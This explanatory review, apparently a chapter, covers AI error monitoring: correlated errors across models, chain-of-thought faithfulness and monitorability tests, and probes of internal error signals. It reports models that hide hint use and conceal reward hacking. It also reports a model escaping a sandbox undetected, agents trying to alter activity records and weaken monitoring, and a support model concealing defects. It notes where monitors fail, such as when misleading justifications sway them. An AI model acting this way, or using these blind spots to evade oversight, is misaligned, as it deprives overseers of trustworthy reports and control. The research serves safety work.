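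Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, whereas about 126 would be expected if the programs failed independently. On two cases, eight of the 27 failed together. About half of the 45 faults involved more than one program, and every shared fault the researchers had examined appeared in programs from both universities. For example, to test whether three points lie on a line, several programmers checked for an angle of zero at one of the points but forgot that 180 degrees also means a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder and lead different people to the same mistake. They didn't blame the specification, which had already been debugged in an earlier experiment. In a follow-up, Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how people develop software would do little to reduce these shared faults.

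Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 attempts passed the initial tests. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the failures occurred because programs looking for the smallest circle around three points computed the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger than necessary. Agents from different developers made this mistake in all three languages.

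Voting still reduced failures. The average fell from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three, and the worst group failed 419 times, compared with 10,469 for the worst program. But that one program accounted for more than half of all the failures, and two better ones can easily outvote it. Otherwise the benefit was small. At the 95th percentile, a single program failed 429 times and a group of three 419 times. Voting helped much less with the mistake that many programs shared.

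### How often models make the same mistake

Studies of question answering have found similar overlaps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same answer when both are wrong, and that more accurate models do so more often. In an extreme case, two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reported that models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. If their errors were independent, 15 models that were each only 80% accurate would get more than 99% right by majority vote.

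A model's confidence doesn't reliably reveal mistakes it shares with other models. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all missed the same six of 46 difficult science questions. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong answer, both tended to be confident. The sample was too small to show that they agreed on wrong answers more often than they would by chance.

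Percentages like these depend on what researchers count. Suppose an agent and a monitor each get 20 of 100 questions wrong. They both miss 12 of the same questions and give the same wrong answer on 9 of those. Their agreement is 9 out of 12, or 75%, if we count only the questions both missed. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a stricter measure, which divides by all the questions that at least one model missed, giving 9 out of 28, or 32%. A developer choosing a monitor needs to know the share of the agent's errors that the monitor would repeat, which is 9 out of 20, or 45%. This figure is the closest of the three to the shared fraction in the earlier calculation of undetected errors.

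### Errors that survive resampling

A developer without a second model can ask the same one again and treat a different answer as a warning. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, studied the errors this check misses. They call an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all repeat the wrong answer. In tests on science and trivia questions, larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about level or rose slightly. As models improve, self-consistent errors therefore make up a larger share of the remaining errors.

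Tan and colleagues compared ways of detecting errors in four models. A method based on disagreement between samples had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but 0.36 to 0.54 on self-consistent errors, where the model repeats the same wrong answer. The score can fall below 0.5 because the model's answers to questions it gets right sometimes vary in wording or content, so the method can rate them as less reliable than the repeated wrong answers. Asking the model directly whether its answer was true worked a little better on self-consistent errors, with AUROCs of 0.53 to 0.75.

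A second model can catch many of these errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This figure isn't directly comparable with the 87% agreement on Colombian law, which covers only questions that the models being compared had failed, on a test with a few fixed options per question. The 9.6% is a share of all the questions where Qwen made a self-consistent error, including those Llama got right, and it counts only cases where Llama repeated the same mistake in every sample. Both models date from 2024, and if more accurate models do make more similar errors, the overlap between current models may be higher.

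### A monitor that reads each step

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Content Safety*, built a monitor that runs alongside a reasoning model and reads each step as it appears. It receives the problem and all the steps so far, along with a list of nine types of error, such as a calculation error, a contradiction or a reasoning loop. If it finds an error in the newest step, it stops the model.

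The researchers tried four models as the monitor on 450 flawed chains of thought. GPT-4o identified the exact step containing the first error in 69% of them, and Gemini-3-Flash did so in 87%. A smaller model trained to score steps in mathematics did so in 68%. Gemini-3-Flash also raised two false alarms on 193 sound chains, a rate of about 1%, though with a sample of that size the true rate could plausibly be as high as 3.7%.

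Much of this success came from giving the monitor a list of error types to check against. Without the list, Gemini's score fell from 87% to 63%, and it located only 2% of reasoning loops instead of 94%. Even with the list, the four monitors found only 34–50% of the cases where the model had ignored a condition in the problem. These omissions are harder to spot because the evidence is something missing from the text.

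Many of the flawed chains came from deliberate attacks, which can leave obvious traces. In one attack, false reasoning in the prompt led DeepSeek-V3.2 to a wrong answer 78% of the time. The monitor reduced this to zero by stopping the model, which doesn't produce a correct answer. The monitor also divides the reasoning into steps at blank lines, so when a model got stuck in a loop that contained no blank lines, the monitor received the whole loop as one step. That run took 50 seconds with the monitor and 42 without it.

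Wang and colleagues didn't have the reasoning model check its own steps with the same list, so their results don't show that a separate model was necessary. A fresh copy of the reasoning model might have done as well.

### A fresh context, another model or an outside test

Moving the review to a new conversation is the change that takes the least computation. It takes somewhat more than a follow-up question, because the model can't reuse its processing of the earlier conversation. In the bug-fixing experiment, a new conversation made the model's ratings almost perfectly match the results of the project's own tests, which determined which patches were correct.

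*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) found a smaller benefit. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, documentation and presentation scripts, and had Claude Opus 4.6 look for them. A review in a fresh session found 27% of the errors, and 32% of its complaints were right. One review in the original session found 28%, with 26% of complaints right, and the overall difference was not statistically significant. The fresh session clearly beat a second review in the original session, which found 23% of the errors with 21% of complaints right. This evidence is weak, because the fresh session came first in only one of three runs and Song excluded one set of reviews after failing to verify the records. The benefit may also have been small because the errors were planted. Self-attribution bias is strongest for work the model produced itself, so a test with errors from elsewhere will tend to understate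 the value of a fresh session.

A different model could help with mistakes that a fresh copy would repeat. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested this across 37 models and nine sets of questions in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*. They gave the verifier only the problem and the proposed answer, even when it was judging its own work, so the conversation couldn't bias it. They measured the gain from verification as the share of accepted answers that were right minus the solver's original accuracy. If a solver is right 60% of the time and 75% of the answers the verifier accepts are right, the gain is 15 percentage points.

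Gains were largest when the verifier came from another model family and smallest when models checked themselves. The more a verifier's own solutions resembled the solver's, the more wrong answers it accepted. Reasoning training made Qwen models better at checking other families but worse at checking themselves, possibly because they had already done much of the checking while solving the problem. Qwen3, for example, wrote phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of its solutions.

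Some of the difference may come from how Lu and colleagues measured the gain. A strong model that checks itself is already accurate, so it has little room to improve, while the other families include weaker solvers with more errors to remove. But this can't easily explain why verifiers accepted more wrong answers from similar models. Verification also helped more on Sudoku, logic and mathematics than on questions of fact, where checking an answer takes the same knowledge as producing it.

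An outside test can catch an error that every model would make, but only if someone has written a test for that case. *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models* (2026) examined how much of the benefit comes from running the test. A model trained to predict a program's output used its predictions to choose between solutions to programming problems, and did only slightly worse than a system that ran the tests. The predictions still relied on tests from outside the model, so having a good test may matter more than running it. With small models, using one version trained to solve problems and another trained to predict outputs also worked better than using a single version trained for both, even though the two versions started from the same weights.

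Most of these gains concern errors, which can be checked against a right answer. Rule violations are harder to test from outside. A program can detect that an agent has edited a protected file, but it can't generally determine whether an email discloses something confidential. A developer still needs a person or a model to judge that, and in the email experiment, Claude Opus 4 sometimes recognised the leak only when the leak was no longer presented as its own action.

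## Tests of whether written reasoning shows what drives the answer

When a monitor has to judge an ambiguous action, such as an email that may disclose something confidential, the reasoning the agent wrote beforehand can help a lot, but only if it reflects what led the agent to act. Researchers test this mainly by planting a hint in a question and checking whether the model mentions using it, or by altering the model's reasoning and checking whether its answer changes.

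### Planting a hint

Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) ran an influential early hint test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions in prompts biased toward a particular answer. In some prompts, the right answer to every worked example was (A), and in others the user suggested an answer. The biases lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 explanations that supported a biased answer, and only one mentioned the bias.

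To see how such a test works, suppose a researcher asks a model 200 questions with four options each. The researcher then asks them all again, adding that a professor favours a particular option, which is always wrong and never the one the model chose the first time. The model keeps its answer on 120 questions, switches to the professor's option on 60, and switches to another option on 20. In 15 of the 60 cases where it switched to the professor's option, its chain of thought gives the professor's opinion as a reason. The admission rate is

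15 / 60 = 25%.

Some of those 60 switches probably had nothing to do with the professor, because models often give different answers when asked the same question twice. The 20 other switches went to the two remaining options, about 10 to each, so roughly 10 of the switches to the professor's option were probably due to chance. The hint therefore caused about 50 switches, which makes the corrected admission rate 15 / 50, or 30%.

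*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) tested two reasoning models with six kinds of hint. When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average and DeepSeek R1 39%. For the more worrying hints, such as answers the model had apparently obtained without authorisation, the rates were 20% and 29%. The researchers also trained models in six settings where a wrong answer could earn full reward. The models learned to exploit this flaw on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

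An admission rate doesn't show how often a model follows hints. A model that followed only four hints and admitted one would also score 25%, but it would have failed to admit three uses instead of 45. The rate also depends on what counts as an admission, since a model may mention the professor's opinion, say it will ignore it, and then choose the professor's answer anyway. More fundamentally, the test can detect only a cause that the researcher can add and remove. If training has left a model with a habit of choosing longer answers, that habit is present with and without the hint, so the comparison won't reveal it.

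Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) tried to measure hidden influence directly in *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models*, which gave six open models eight kinds of misleading cue. Their measure multiplies the share of answers that switched to the cued option by the share of all responses that didn't mention using the cue. This is accurate only if a model is equally likely to mention a cue whether or not it follows it. For example, suppose a model is given a professor's opinion as a hint in 200 cases, switches to the hinted answer in 60, and mentions the hint in 15 of those. Suppose it also discusses the opinion in 85 of the other 140 cases, and that these count as mentions. It then mentions the hint in half of its responses, so the formula gives 30% × 50% = 15%, or 30 hidden uses, when the actual number is 45.

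The raw switching rates don't have this problem. As models grew, the share of answers that switched to the cued option fell only from about 27% to 20%. But cues that offered unauthorised information had more effect on a larger model. On ethics questions, they swayed 66% of answers from Qwen3-4B and 82% from Qwen3-14B.

### Altering the reasoning

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested how much models' answers depended on their written reasoning. They cut the reasoning short, added mistakes to it, reworded it, or replaced it with meaningless filler. The dependence varied widely between tasks, and on most tasks it was weaker in larger, more capable models. Filler didn't improve accuracy, so the benefit of reasoning came from more than the extra computation. Rewording reduced accuracy little, which suggests that the models weren't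 storing information in particular phrases.

If a model gives the same answer after someone adds a mistake to its reasoning, it may have ignored the text, or it may have noticed the mistake and corrected it without writing this down. The models that Phan and colleagues tested often gave the right answer after their written reasoning had reached a wrong one. The answer alone doesn't show whether a model ignored the text or silently corrected the mistake, but in either case the text was a poor guide to the answer.

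A chain of thought can also pass this test and fail the hint test. Suppose a model follows the professor's hint but writes a scientific argument for that option and never mentions the professor. If deleting the argument changes the answer, the chain of thought passes this test because the argument affected the answer. It still fails the hint test because it leaves out the hint, which also affected the answer.

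Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) developed a finer test, which Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) used in *Monitorability Is Trainable*. The model continues many times from longer and longer portions of a chain of thought, and the test checks whether any added passage shifts the probability of the final answer by more than 10 percentage points. Such a passage appeared in 42% of the chains that the open model GPT-OSS-120B wrote on graduate-level science questions, but in only 15% of those that the smaller GPT-OSS-20B wrote on ethical judgements with two possible answers. The other chains may still have influenced the answer, since many small shifts can add up, but when one verdict is already very probable at the start, the chain may serve mainly to justify it.

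### What a monitor needs from the text

Faithfulness is a stricter requirement than monitorability, since an incomplete account can still reveal what an agent is doing. But a faithful account doesn't help if the monitor misjudges it. Yang and colleagues describe one case in which a model openly relied on a misleading cue and the monitor accepted this as reasonable. In another, a model gave a plausible justification for the cued answer, but the monitor flagged it.

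That monitor was also far too sensitive. The researchers estimate that in about 55% of Qwen3-14B's responses, the model kept its original answer and the monitor still raised an alarm. This estimate is rough because it again multiplies two averages. Such a monitor would catch many hidden uses of a hint just by flagging nearly everything.

Guan, Wang and colleagues, whose *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) set out OpenAI's way of measuring monitorability, therefore score hits and false alarms together. They use three types of test. In an intervention test, researchers change the input, as in a hint test, and the monitor has to tell whether this changed the model's behaviour. In a process test, it has to identify how the model solved a problem. In an outcome-property test, it has to tell whether the output has some property, such as code that cheats on its tests. The score, called g-mean², is

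hit rate × (1 − false-alarm rate).

A monitor with a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5% has a g-mean² of 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76. A monitor that always or never raises an alarm scores zero. If only 1% of actions were bad, accuracy would be misleading, because a monitor that never raised an alarm would be 99% accurate. But g-mean², like the AUROC, doesn't account for the base rate.

Intervention tests have the same problem with chance as the worked example. If a researcher selects the questions on which a hint seems to matter, they will include some where the answer changed by chance. In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of their test data and a "cross-fit" filter intended to make the results less sensitive to such noise. Cross-fitting generally means selecting cases with one part of the data and measuring them with another, so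 that the same chance result doesn't affect both steps.

*Monitoring Monitorability* found most frontier models fairly, but not perfectly, monitorable. Longer chains of thought were generally easier to monitor. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could match a larger one's ability and be easier to monitor, though it needed more computation.

### Reasoning that a task requires

Korbak and colleagues distinguish between the necessity and the propensity for a model to think out loud. A model may be unable to solve a hard problem without writing out its reasoning. On easier tasks, it may write out its reasoning from habit and could do just as well without it.

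The difference matters because a model can leave out commentary and still reach its answer. If a question comes with the hint "the answer is 42", the model can copy the number and write any explanation. If the hint instead gives the answer as the result of a calculation too long to do internally, the model has to write out some of the calculation to use the hint. Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) reported this pattern in *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. Dhoot's *Where does hint following and concealment arise* reports replicating it in eleven models, which readily followed simple hints, even wrong ones, but wrote out the reasoning when a hint required computation.

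This helps explain why Chen and colleagues found such low admission rates in models that reason at length. Copying a hint was always easy, even when the question was hard. Whether a model needs written reasoning to misbehave depends on how hard the misbehaviour is, and a difficult task can offer an easy way to cheat. A coding agent may need pages of reasoning to understand a bug but almost none to change a test's expected output, so a monitor can catch the edit in advance only if the agent is in the habit of mentioning it. A plan to disable several safeguards in the right order would probably need much more written reasoning. But Korbak and colleagues leave open whether the most serious harms all require difficult reasoning, particularly as people give agents more access.

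### Why the opportunity is fragile

Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, think monitoring chains of thought is worth investing in, partly because of how developers train reasoning models. The training they describe rewards a model for its final answer, whatever reasoning it wrote first. This puts little pressure on the reasoning to look good, so it can still reveal intentions that the model has learned to keep out of its answers. Developers have used chains of thought to find misbehaviour, hidden goals and faulty tests.

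Changes in training or design could remove the advantage of being able to read a model's reasoning. In reinforcement learning, a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. With enough of it, the reasoning may drift away from readable English, because nothing rewards clarity. A developer may also grade the reasoning itself, for example to make it shorter or more polite. Even training the answers to please people may change the reasoning, because the same weights produce both. New designs could also let models reason at length internally without writing any of it down.

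*Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) identifies badly specified rewards as another cause of reasoning that is harder to monitor. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues give an example in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026). They trained 7-billion-parameter models on two tasks with flawed graders. On mathematics problems, the grader accepted any negative number. On translating mathematical statements into a formal language, it checked only the syntax. Although the reward did not depend on the chain of thought, the models learned to write what looked like honest reasoning and then give an answer that exploited the flaw. The accuracy of a monitor reading the text dropped sharply, and it dropped further when the researchers also rewarded the models for satisfying the monitor.

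Reinforcement learning doesn't always make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* describes earlier results as inconsistent, with some models learning to hide their reasoning and others remaining readable under pressure. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* examines reports that monitorability improves early in this kind of training, and finds that the gains depend strongly on the data, especially its diversity and whether it includes practice at following instructions. *Monitoring Monitorability* found no material decline from reinforcement learning at the scale OpenAI was then using. Developers therefore have to measure the effect of each training run.

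Korbak and colleagues want developers to publish such measurements and use them in decisions, for example by returning to an earlier version of a model if monitorability falls during training. They do not recommend that developers preserve monitorability in every case. Grading the reasoning might be worthwhile if it made a model much safer and only slightly harder to monitor.

### How far models can control what they write

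A model that could choose what appeared in its chain of thought could leave out whatever a monitor was looking for. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported tests of this ability on 13 reasoning models. Each of the more than 13,000 tasks combined a question or coding task from an existing benchmark with an instruction about the reasoning, such as to write only in lower case or avoid certain words. The models complied between 0.1% and 15.4% of the time. In one example from the accompanying paper, *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control their Chains of Thought*, the model is told to reason about genetics without using the word "chromosome". Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed instructions like this 5% of the time.

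Many of the models wrote that they were breaking the instruction and then kept breaking it, which in Nelson and Narens's terms is monitoring without control.

Larger models controlled their reasoning somewhat better. Control got worse when models reasoned for longer, and in one 7-billion-parameter model it fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning on mathematics. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised compliance slightly. Chen, McCarthy and colleagues note in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought* that newer Claude models have less control than older ones. They suggest that the newer models may have had more reinforcement learning, or that training may have put pressure on the older models' reasoning text, but haven't tested either explanation.

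These results are encouraging, but following a formatting instruction is only a stand-in for hiding a bad intention. OpenAI acknowledges this and says it doesn't know why control is so low or whether it will stay low.

OpenAI's next study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), was less reassuring. It measured how well models control their reasoning text and how much they can do without writing any. Models that had become better at predicting text in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, could solve more without written reasoning. Some changes in architecture had the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models could increase models' control over their reasoning text.

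The finding on reinforcement learning seems to contradict the March result, but the earlier decline came from one small model trained only on mathematics. Together, the studies suggest that the effect depends on the model and on what the training rewards. Wang, Low and colleagues call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability. They still expect models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as developers scale them up.

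### The UK AI Security Institute's trends

Taylor and colleagues at UK AISI reached a similar conclusion in December 2026, after tracking these properties in pre-release tests of frontier models. They report that many of the properties are weakening, some faster than they had expected. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. The limit for the models tested before it was about six minutes. Models are therefore becoming able to do reasoning without writing it down where they once had to.

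Newer models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when instructed to, although they had difficulty doing so over tens of thousands of words. The study doesn't show how often models omit such content in ordinary use, without being told to.

In another test, the institute told models to try to escape a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor watched their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest simulated sandbox, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with under 15% for earlier models. This was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and it refused to try in 64% of all its test runs. If it refused equally often in the weakest sandbox, it escaped undetected in about 16% of runs there. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complex actions.

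The sandbox test shows what a developer loses if written reasoning becomes uninformative, though it doesn't measure whether that reasoning is truthful. Without informative reasoning, a monitor has to rely on the model's actions alone, and newer models can get past such a monitor more often than older ones can.

Models also seem increasingly aware that they may be observed. According to 凤凰网, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of the runs in one test, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote that evaluators were reading its chain of thought. OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when they knew a monitor was watching. A model may behave well in such a test because it is being observed, so the result may be weak evidence of how it behaves when it thinks nobody is reading.

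Developers report the same decline. Google DeepMind says that Gemini 4 Argon is less monitorable than its predecessors, and OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is much less monitorable. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) reports that OpenAI attributes this to Astra writing out its reasoning less often than earlier models, which OpenAI says was unintentional. Written reasoning can still be revealing. When OpenAI's agents tried to alter their own activity records and weaken the monitoring of internal work, their reasoning remained transparent, and the independent evaluator METR found no evidence that they had successfully tampered with it.

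### Rewarding informative reasoning

Anwar and colleagues propose training models to write more informative reasoning. Their theory uses a prompt *X*, a chain of thought *Z*, an output *O* and some property *Y* of the output, such as whether the code cheats. Mutual information, written *I*, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Anwar and colleagues prove that reading the chain of thought can improve an ideal monitor's accuracy, compared with reading the prompt alone, by at most

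√(2 × *I*(*Y*; *Z* | *X*)).

If the reasoning contains 0.02 nats (natural-log units) of information about cheating, the gain can't exceed 20 percentage points, and if it contains none, there is no gain.

A developer usually doesn't know in advance which properties will matter, so Anwar and colleagues reward information about the whole output, *I*(*O*; *Z* | *X*). The chain of thought can help a monitor only if this quantity is above zero, but a positive value doesn't guarantee that it will. For example, a monitor might learn from the reasoning which sorting method a program uses without learning whether the program cheats.

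To estimate the information, the method has a model attempt the same prompt *n* times. It then asks how much likelier each output is after its own chain of thought than after a typical chain from the group. For attempt *i*, the reward is

*rᵢ* = (1 / length of *oᵢ*) × log [*P*(*oᵢ* | *x*, *zᵢ*) / average over *k* of *P*(*oᵢ* | *x*, *zₖ*)].

Suppose a model makes four attempts, and the first output has a probability of 0.8 after its own reasoning and 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 after the reasoning from the other three. The average is 0.3, so the reward before the adjustment for length is log(0.8 / 0.3), or about 0.98. If the output were equally likely after all four pieces of reasoning, the reward would be log 1 = 0. A model therefore gets no reward for writing the same innocent paragraph whether or not it is about to cheat.

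The first version, in February 2026, added this reward to ordinary training on three tasks with flawed graders. In a coding task, models stopped cheating even though they were also rewarded for satisfying a monitor. In the mathematics task, cheating never became established, and in the translation task it decreased but didn't disappear.

The researchers also had a language model score the reasoning from 0 to 4 on two measures from Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. Legibility is how easily a person can follow the text, and coverage is how completely the text includes the reasoning behind the answer. On the coding task, ordinary training produced a legibility of 4.0 and a coverage of 0.8, so a chain of thought can be clear and still leave out most of what led to the answer. Adding the monitor reward and the information reward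 raised coverage to 2.6 and barely changed legibility.

In October, Anwar and colleagues turned the method into a separate training stage that can repair an already trained model. The objective concentrates on the least informative chains of thought, and it limits how much this stage can change the model's outputs after a given chain. Without this limit, a model might get the reward by giving ordinary words private meanings.

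They tested the repair on a coding model that they had deliberately trained to cheat and conceal it:

| | Before repair | Information reward alone | Reward with the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs that cheat | 86.3% | 10.7% | 26.6% |
| Outputs that really solve the task | 11.2% | 20.7% | 48.6% |
| Monitor's hit rate | 1.4% | 54.5% | 37.4% |
| Monitor's false-alarm rate | 2.9% | 20.1% | 3.9% |

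Which repair looks better depends on the measure. The reward alone gives a g-mean² of about 0.44, compared with 0.36 for the version with the limit, and only 5% of its outputs were cheats that the monitor missed, compared with about 17%. But because cheating becomes rare with the reward alone, only about a quarter of the monitor's alarms would be right, compared with more than three quarters for the version with the limit. The version with the limit also solved more than twice as many tasks.

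Much of the improvement came from the model cheating less, and only part came from it revealing cheats it would have made anyway. The pattern was the same in a second experiment, in which the researchers repaired a customer-support model that had learned to conceal product defects and obscure its reasoning. After the repair, the model denied defects in 24.5% of relevant conversations, down from 55.6%, and a monitor caught 93% of the remaining denials, up from 40%.

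The method also partly reversed the loss of monitorability caused by training a model to write shorter reasoning. On science questions, it recovered 56% of the loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length. But the loss was small, from 3.79 to 3.48 on the four-point scale, and on competition mathematics the method recovered only 24%.

Many researchers have warned against training on the reasoning. OpenAI has committed to not applying training pressure directly to the reasoning of its frontier models. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues advise against using legibility and coverage as training targets, because a model may learn to raise the scores without becoming easier to monitor. Anwar and colleagues' reward involves no monitor that the model could learn to fool, but a model could still learn to satisfy the reward formula without becoming easier to monitor.

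The researchers tested whether a model could game the formula by telling GPT-OSS-120B what the grader rewarded. In one version, the share of reasoning chains that repeated the answer at least twice rose from 4% to 55%, although a judge found deliberate gaming in only about 1% of cases. This suggests the formula is fairly hard to exploit for now. It is unknown whether it would work on a stronger model that had a reason to hide something, because the researchers created most of the failures they repaired by deliberately damaging a model's reasoning.

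### What unfaithful text does to a self-monitor

A model may be better than anyone else at interpreting its own reasoning. Anwar and colleagues trace a monitor's shortfall, compared with an ideal reader of the same text, to two kinds of error. The information gap reflects how badly the monitor predicts what the agent will do after a given chain of thought. The elicitation error reflects how badly it judges whether that behaviour has the property in question. The shortfall in accuracy is at most

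√(2 × (information gap + elicitation error)).

If the monitor uses the agent's own model to make the prediction, the information gap is zero. Anwar and colleagues use this to explain an earlier finding that a model trained to write reasoning with a concealed meaning was its own best monitor. A separate monitor would have had to guess what the text meant.

The proof assumes that the monitor predicts the agent's output from the model's actual probabilities. An ordinary self-monitor instead asks the model for a verdict. Elicitation error would remain even if the prediction were perfect. Khullar and colleagues' results suggest that this error grows when a model judges work that the conversation presents as its own. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to dominate in current models, because these models are still poor at hiding meaning in ordinary text. A separate monitor may therefore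 do better, but the advantage could shift to the self-monitor if reasoning stops being readable.

A developer could have a fresh copy of the model continue the agent's chain of thought several times, then use a separate check to judge the results. For example, if seven of ten continuations change the test file, a program that compares files can alert the developer before the agent acts. The copy is only used to predict what the agent will do, so it doesn't matter whether the copy would judge the edit acceptable.

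This doesn't help a monitor find a cause that the text leaves out. In the hint example, the model hid the professor's influence in 45 cases. If the researcher asks it in the same conversation whether its answer is right, the professor's opinion is still there and may sway the review as it swayed the answer. The argument the model wrote to justify its choice may sway it too. A fresh copy of the model that gets the question without the hint or the argument avoids both influences, and if it answers differently, that would be a reason to investigate. But outside an experiment, nobody knows which part of a long prompt to remove.

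Persuasive text can also mislead a separate monitor. Anwar and colleagues attribute many failures of chain-of-thought monitoring to errors of judgement, including cases where misleading justifications distracted the monitor. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. One precaution is to have the monitor judge the actions before it sees the explanation, so that a good excuse can't affect its judgement.

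Some of what the text omits may still be available inside the model. On three safety benchmarks, Anwar and colleagues used unfinished chains of thought to predict whether a model's reply would be unsafe. Before any repair, and with safe and unsafe replies weighted equally, a probe was right 69–74% of the time, compared with 61–68% for two language models that read the text. This comparison favours the probe because the researchers trained it for the task but only prompted the language models.

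## Measurements of error signals inside the model

The models in Theron's experiment were, on average, more than 95% confident at the step where they made their first mistake. A developer may still be able to find a sign of the mistake in the model's internal calculations.

### How a probe works

As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers for every token (a word or part of a word). These numbers are the model's internal activity. Google's open model Gemma 3 27B has 62 layers, and each list contains 5,376 numbers.

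The simplest kind of probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w*·*x* + *b*))).

Here *x* is the list of numbers, *w* the weights and *b* a constant. To build an error probe, a developer records *x* for many answers known to be right or wrong, then chooses *w* and *b* so that *p* is high for the wrong ones. The developer has to test the probe on new answers, because a probe with thousands of weights can pick up anything that happened to accompany errors in the first set.

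A successful probe shows that the information is present in the model's internal activity, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers alter that activity and see whether the model behaves differently.

### A signal just after the answer

In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) looked for second-order confidence. In Fleming and Daw's model, this kind of confidence comes from a signal partly separate from the one behind the decision. The researchers had Gemma answer 7,227 trivia questions, always choosing the most likely next token, and state its confidence. They then showed it its own answer, asked whether the answer was correct, and let it try again.

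The researchers recorded the model's activity at the line break right after the answer. At each position, a Transformer can use only the text up to that point, so this activity can reflect the question and the answer but not the later request to check the answer.

Gemma answered 75.5% of the questions correctly at first. When asked to check its answers, it rejected 32% of the wrong ones (its hit rate) and 2% of the right ones (its false-alarm rate), so roughly 84% of the answers it rejected were wrong.

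A probe on layer 30 predicted whether Gemma would accept its own answer, scoring an AUROC of 0.986. The best predictor that didn't use internal activity scored 0.908. It combined Gemma's stated confidence, token probabilities and whether the answer was correct. On wrong answers alone, the probe scored 0.958 and the other predictor 0.715. Gemma's stated confidence therefore reflects only part of the information in its activations about whether it will accept an answer.

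These scores measure how well the probe predicts Gemma's verdict, not how well it detects errors. A probe that predicted that verdict perfectly would still miss 68% of the errors.

The researchers also tested whether the activity could predict which errors Gemma would fix. Gemma changed 856 of its wrong answers, and about a third of the new answers were right. Its stated confidence and the strength of its verdict together did not predict which of these would be right (AUROC 0.475). The probe scored 0.614, slightly better than guessing. It scored 0.774 with the smaller model Qwen 2.5 7B, and 0.81–0.86 when Gemma was correcting wrong answers that the researchers had supplied.

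Kumaran and colleagues compare this to the difference between recall and recognition. Someone who can't recall a name may still recognise that a suggested one is wrong. The probe still improved the predictions after the researchers added a separate estimate of whether Gemma knew the answer, so its signal reflected more than question difficulty.

To test whether Gemma uses the signal, researchers replaced the answer in the prompt with uninformative averages, which almost eliminated Gemma's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Restoring the original activity at the line break alone brought back about 74% of that ability. Restoring it at either of two later positions brought back none, even though a probe could read the verdict there too. Gemma can therefore use the signal at the line break, but some of what a probe can read has no effect on Gemma's verdict. Deleting the activity at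 the line break did not reduce the ability while the last token of the answer still carried the same information, so Gemma does not depend on the line break.

### Errors in individual steps

Trivia answers are a few words long, but a monitor for an agent has to find the wrong step in a long piece of reasoning. Ma, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Meta-Cognition, but Need a Good Lens*, tested six measures that need no training. Four use the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens. Entropy, for example, is high when the probability is spread over many tokens. The other two track how the model's internal activity changes from layer to layer. Three models solved mathematics problems, and another model trained to score mathematical steps judged each one.

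The measures correlated with that model's scores on school-level problems, and entropy looked the most promising. The correlation dropped sharply on harder problems, where a monitor would have more errors to find.

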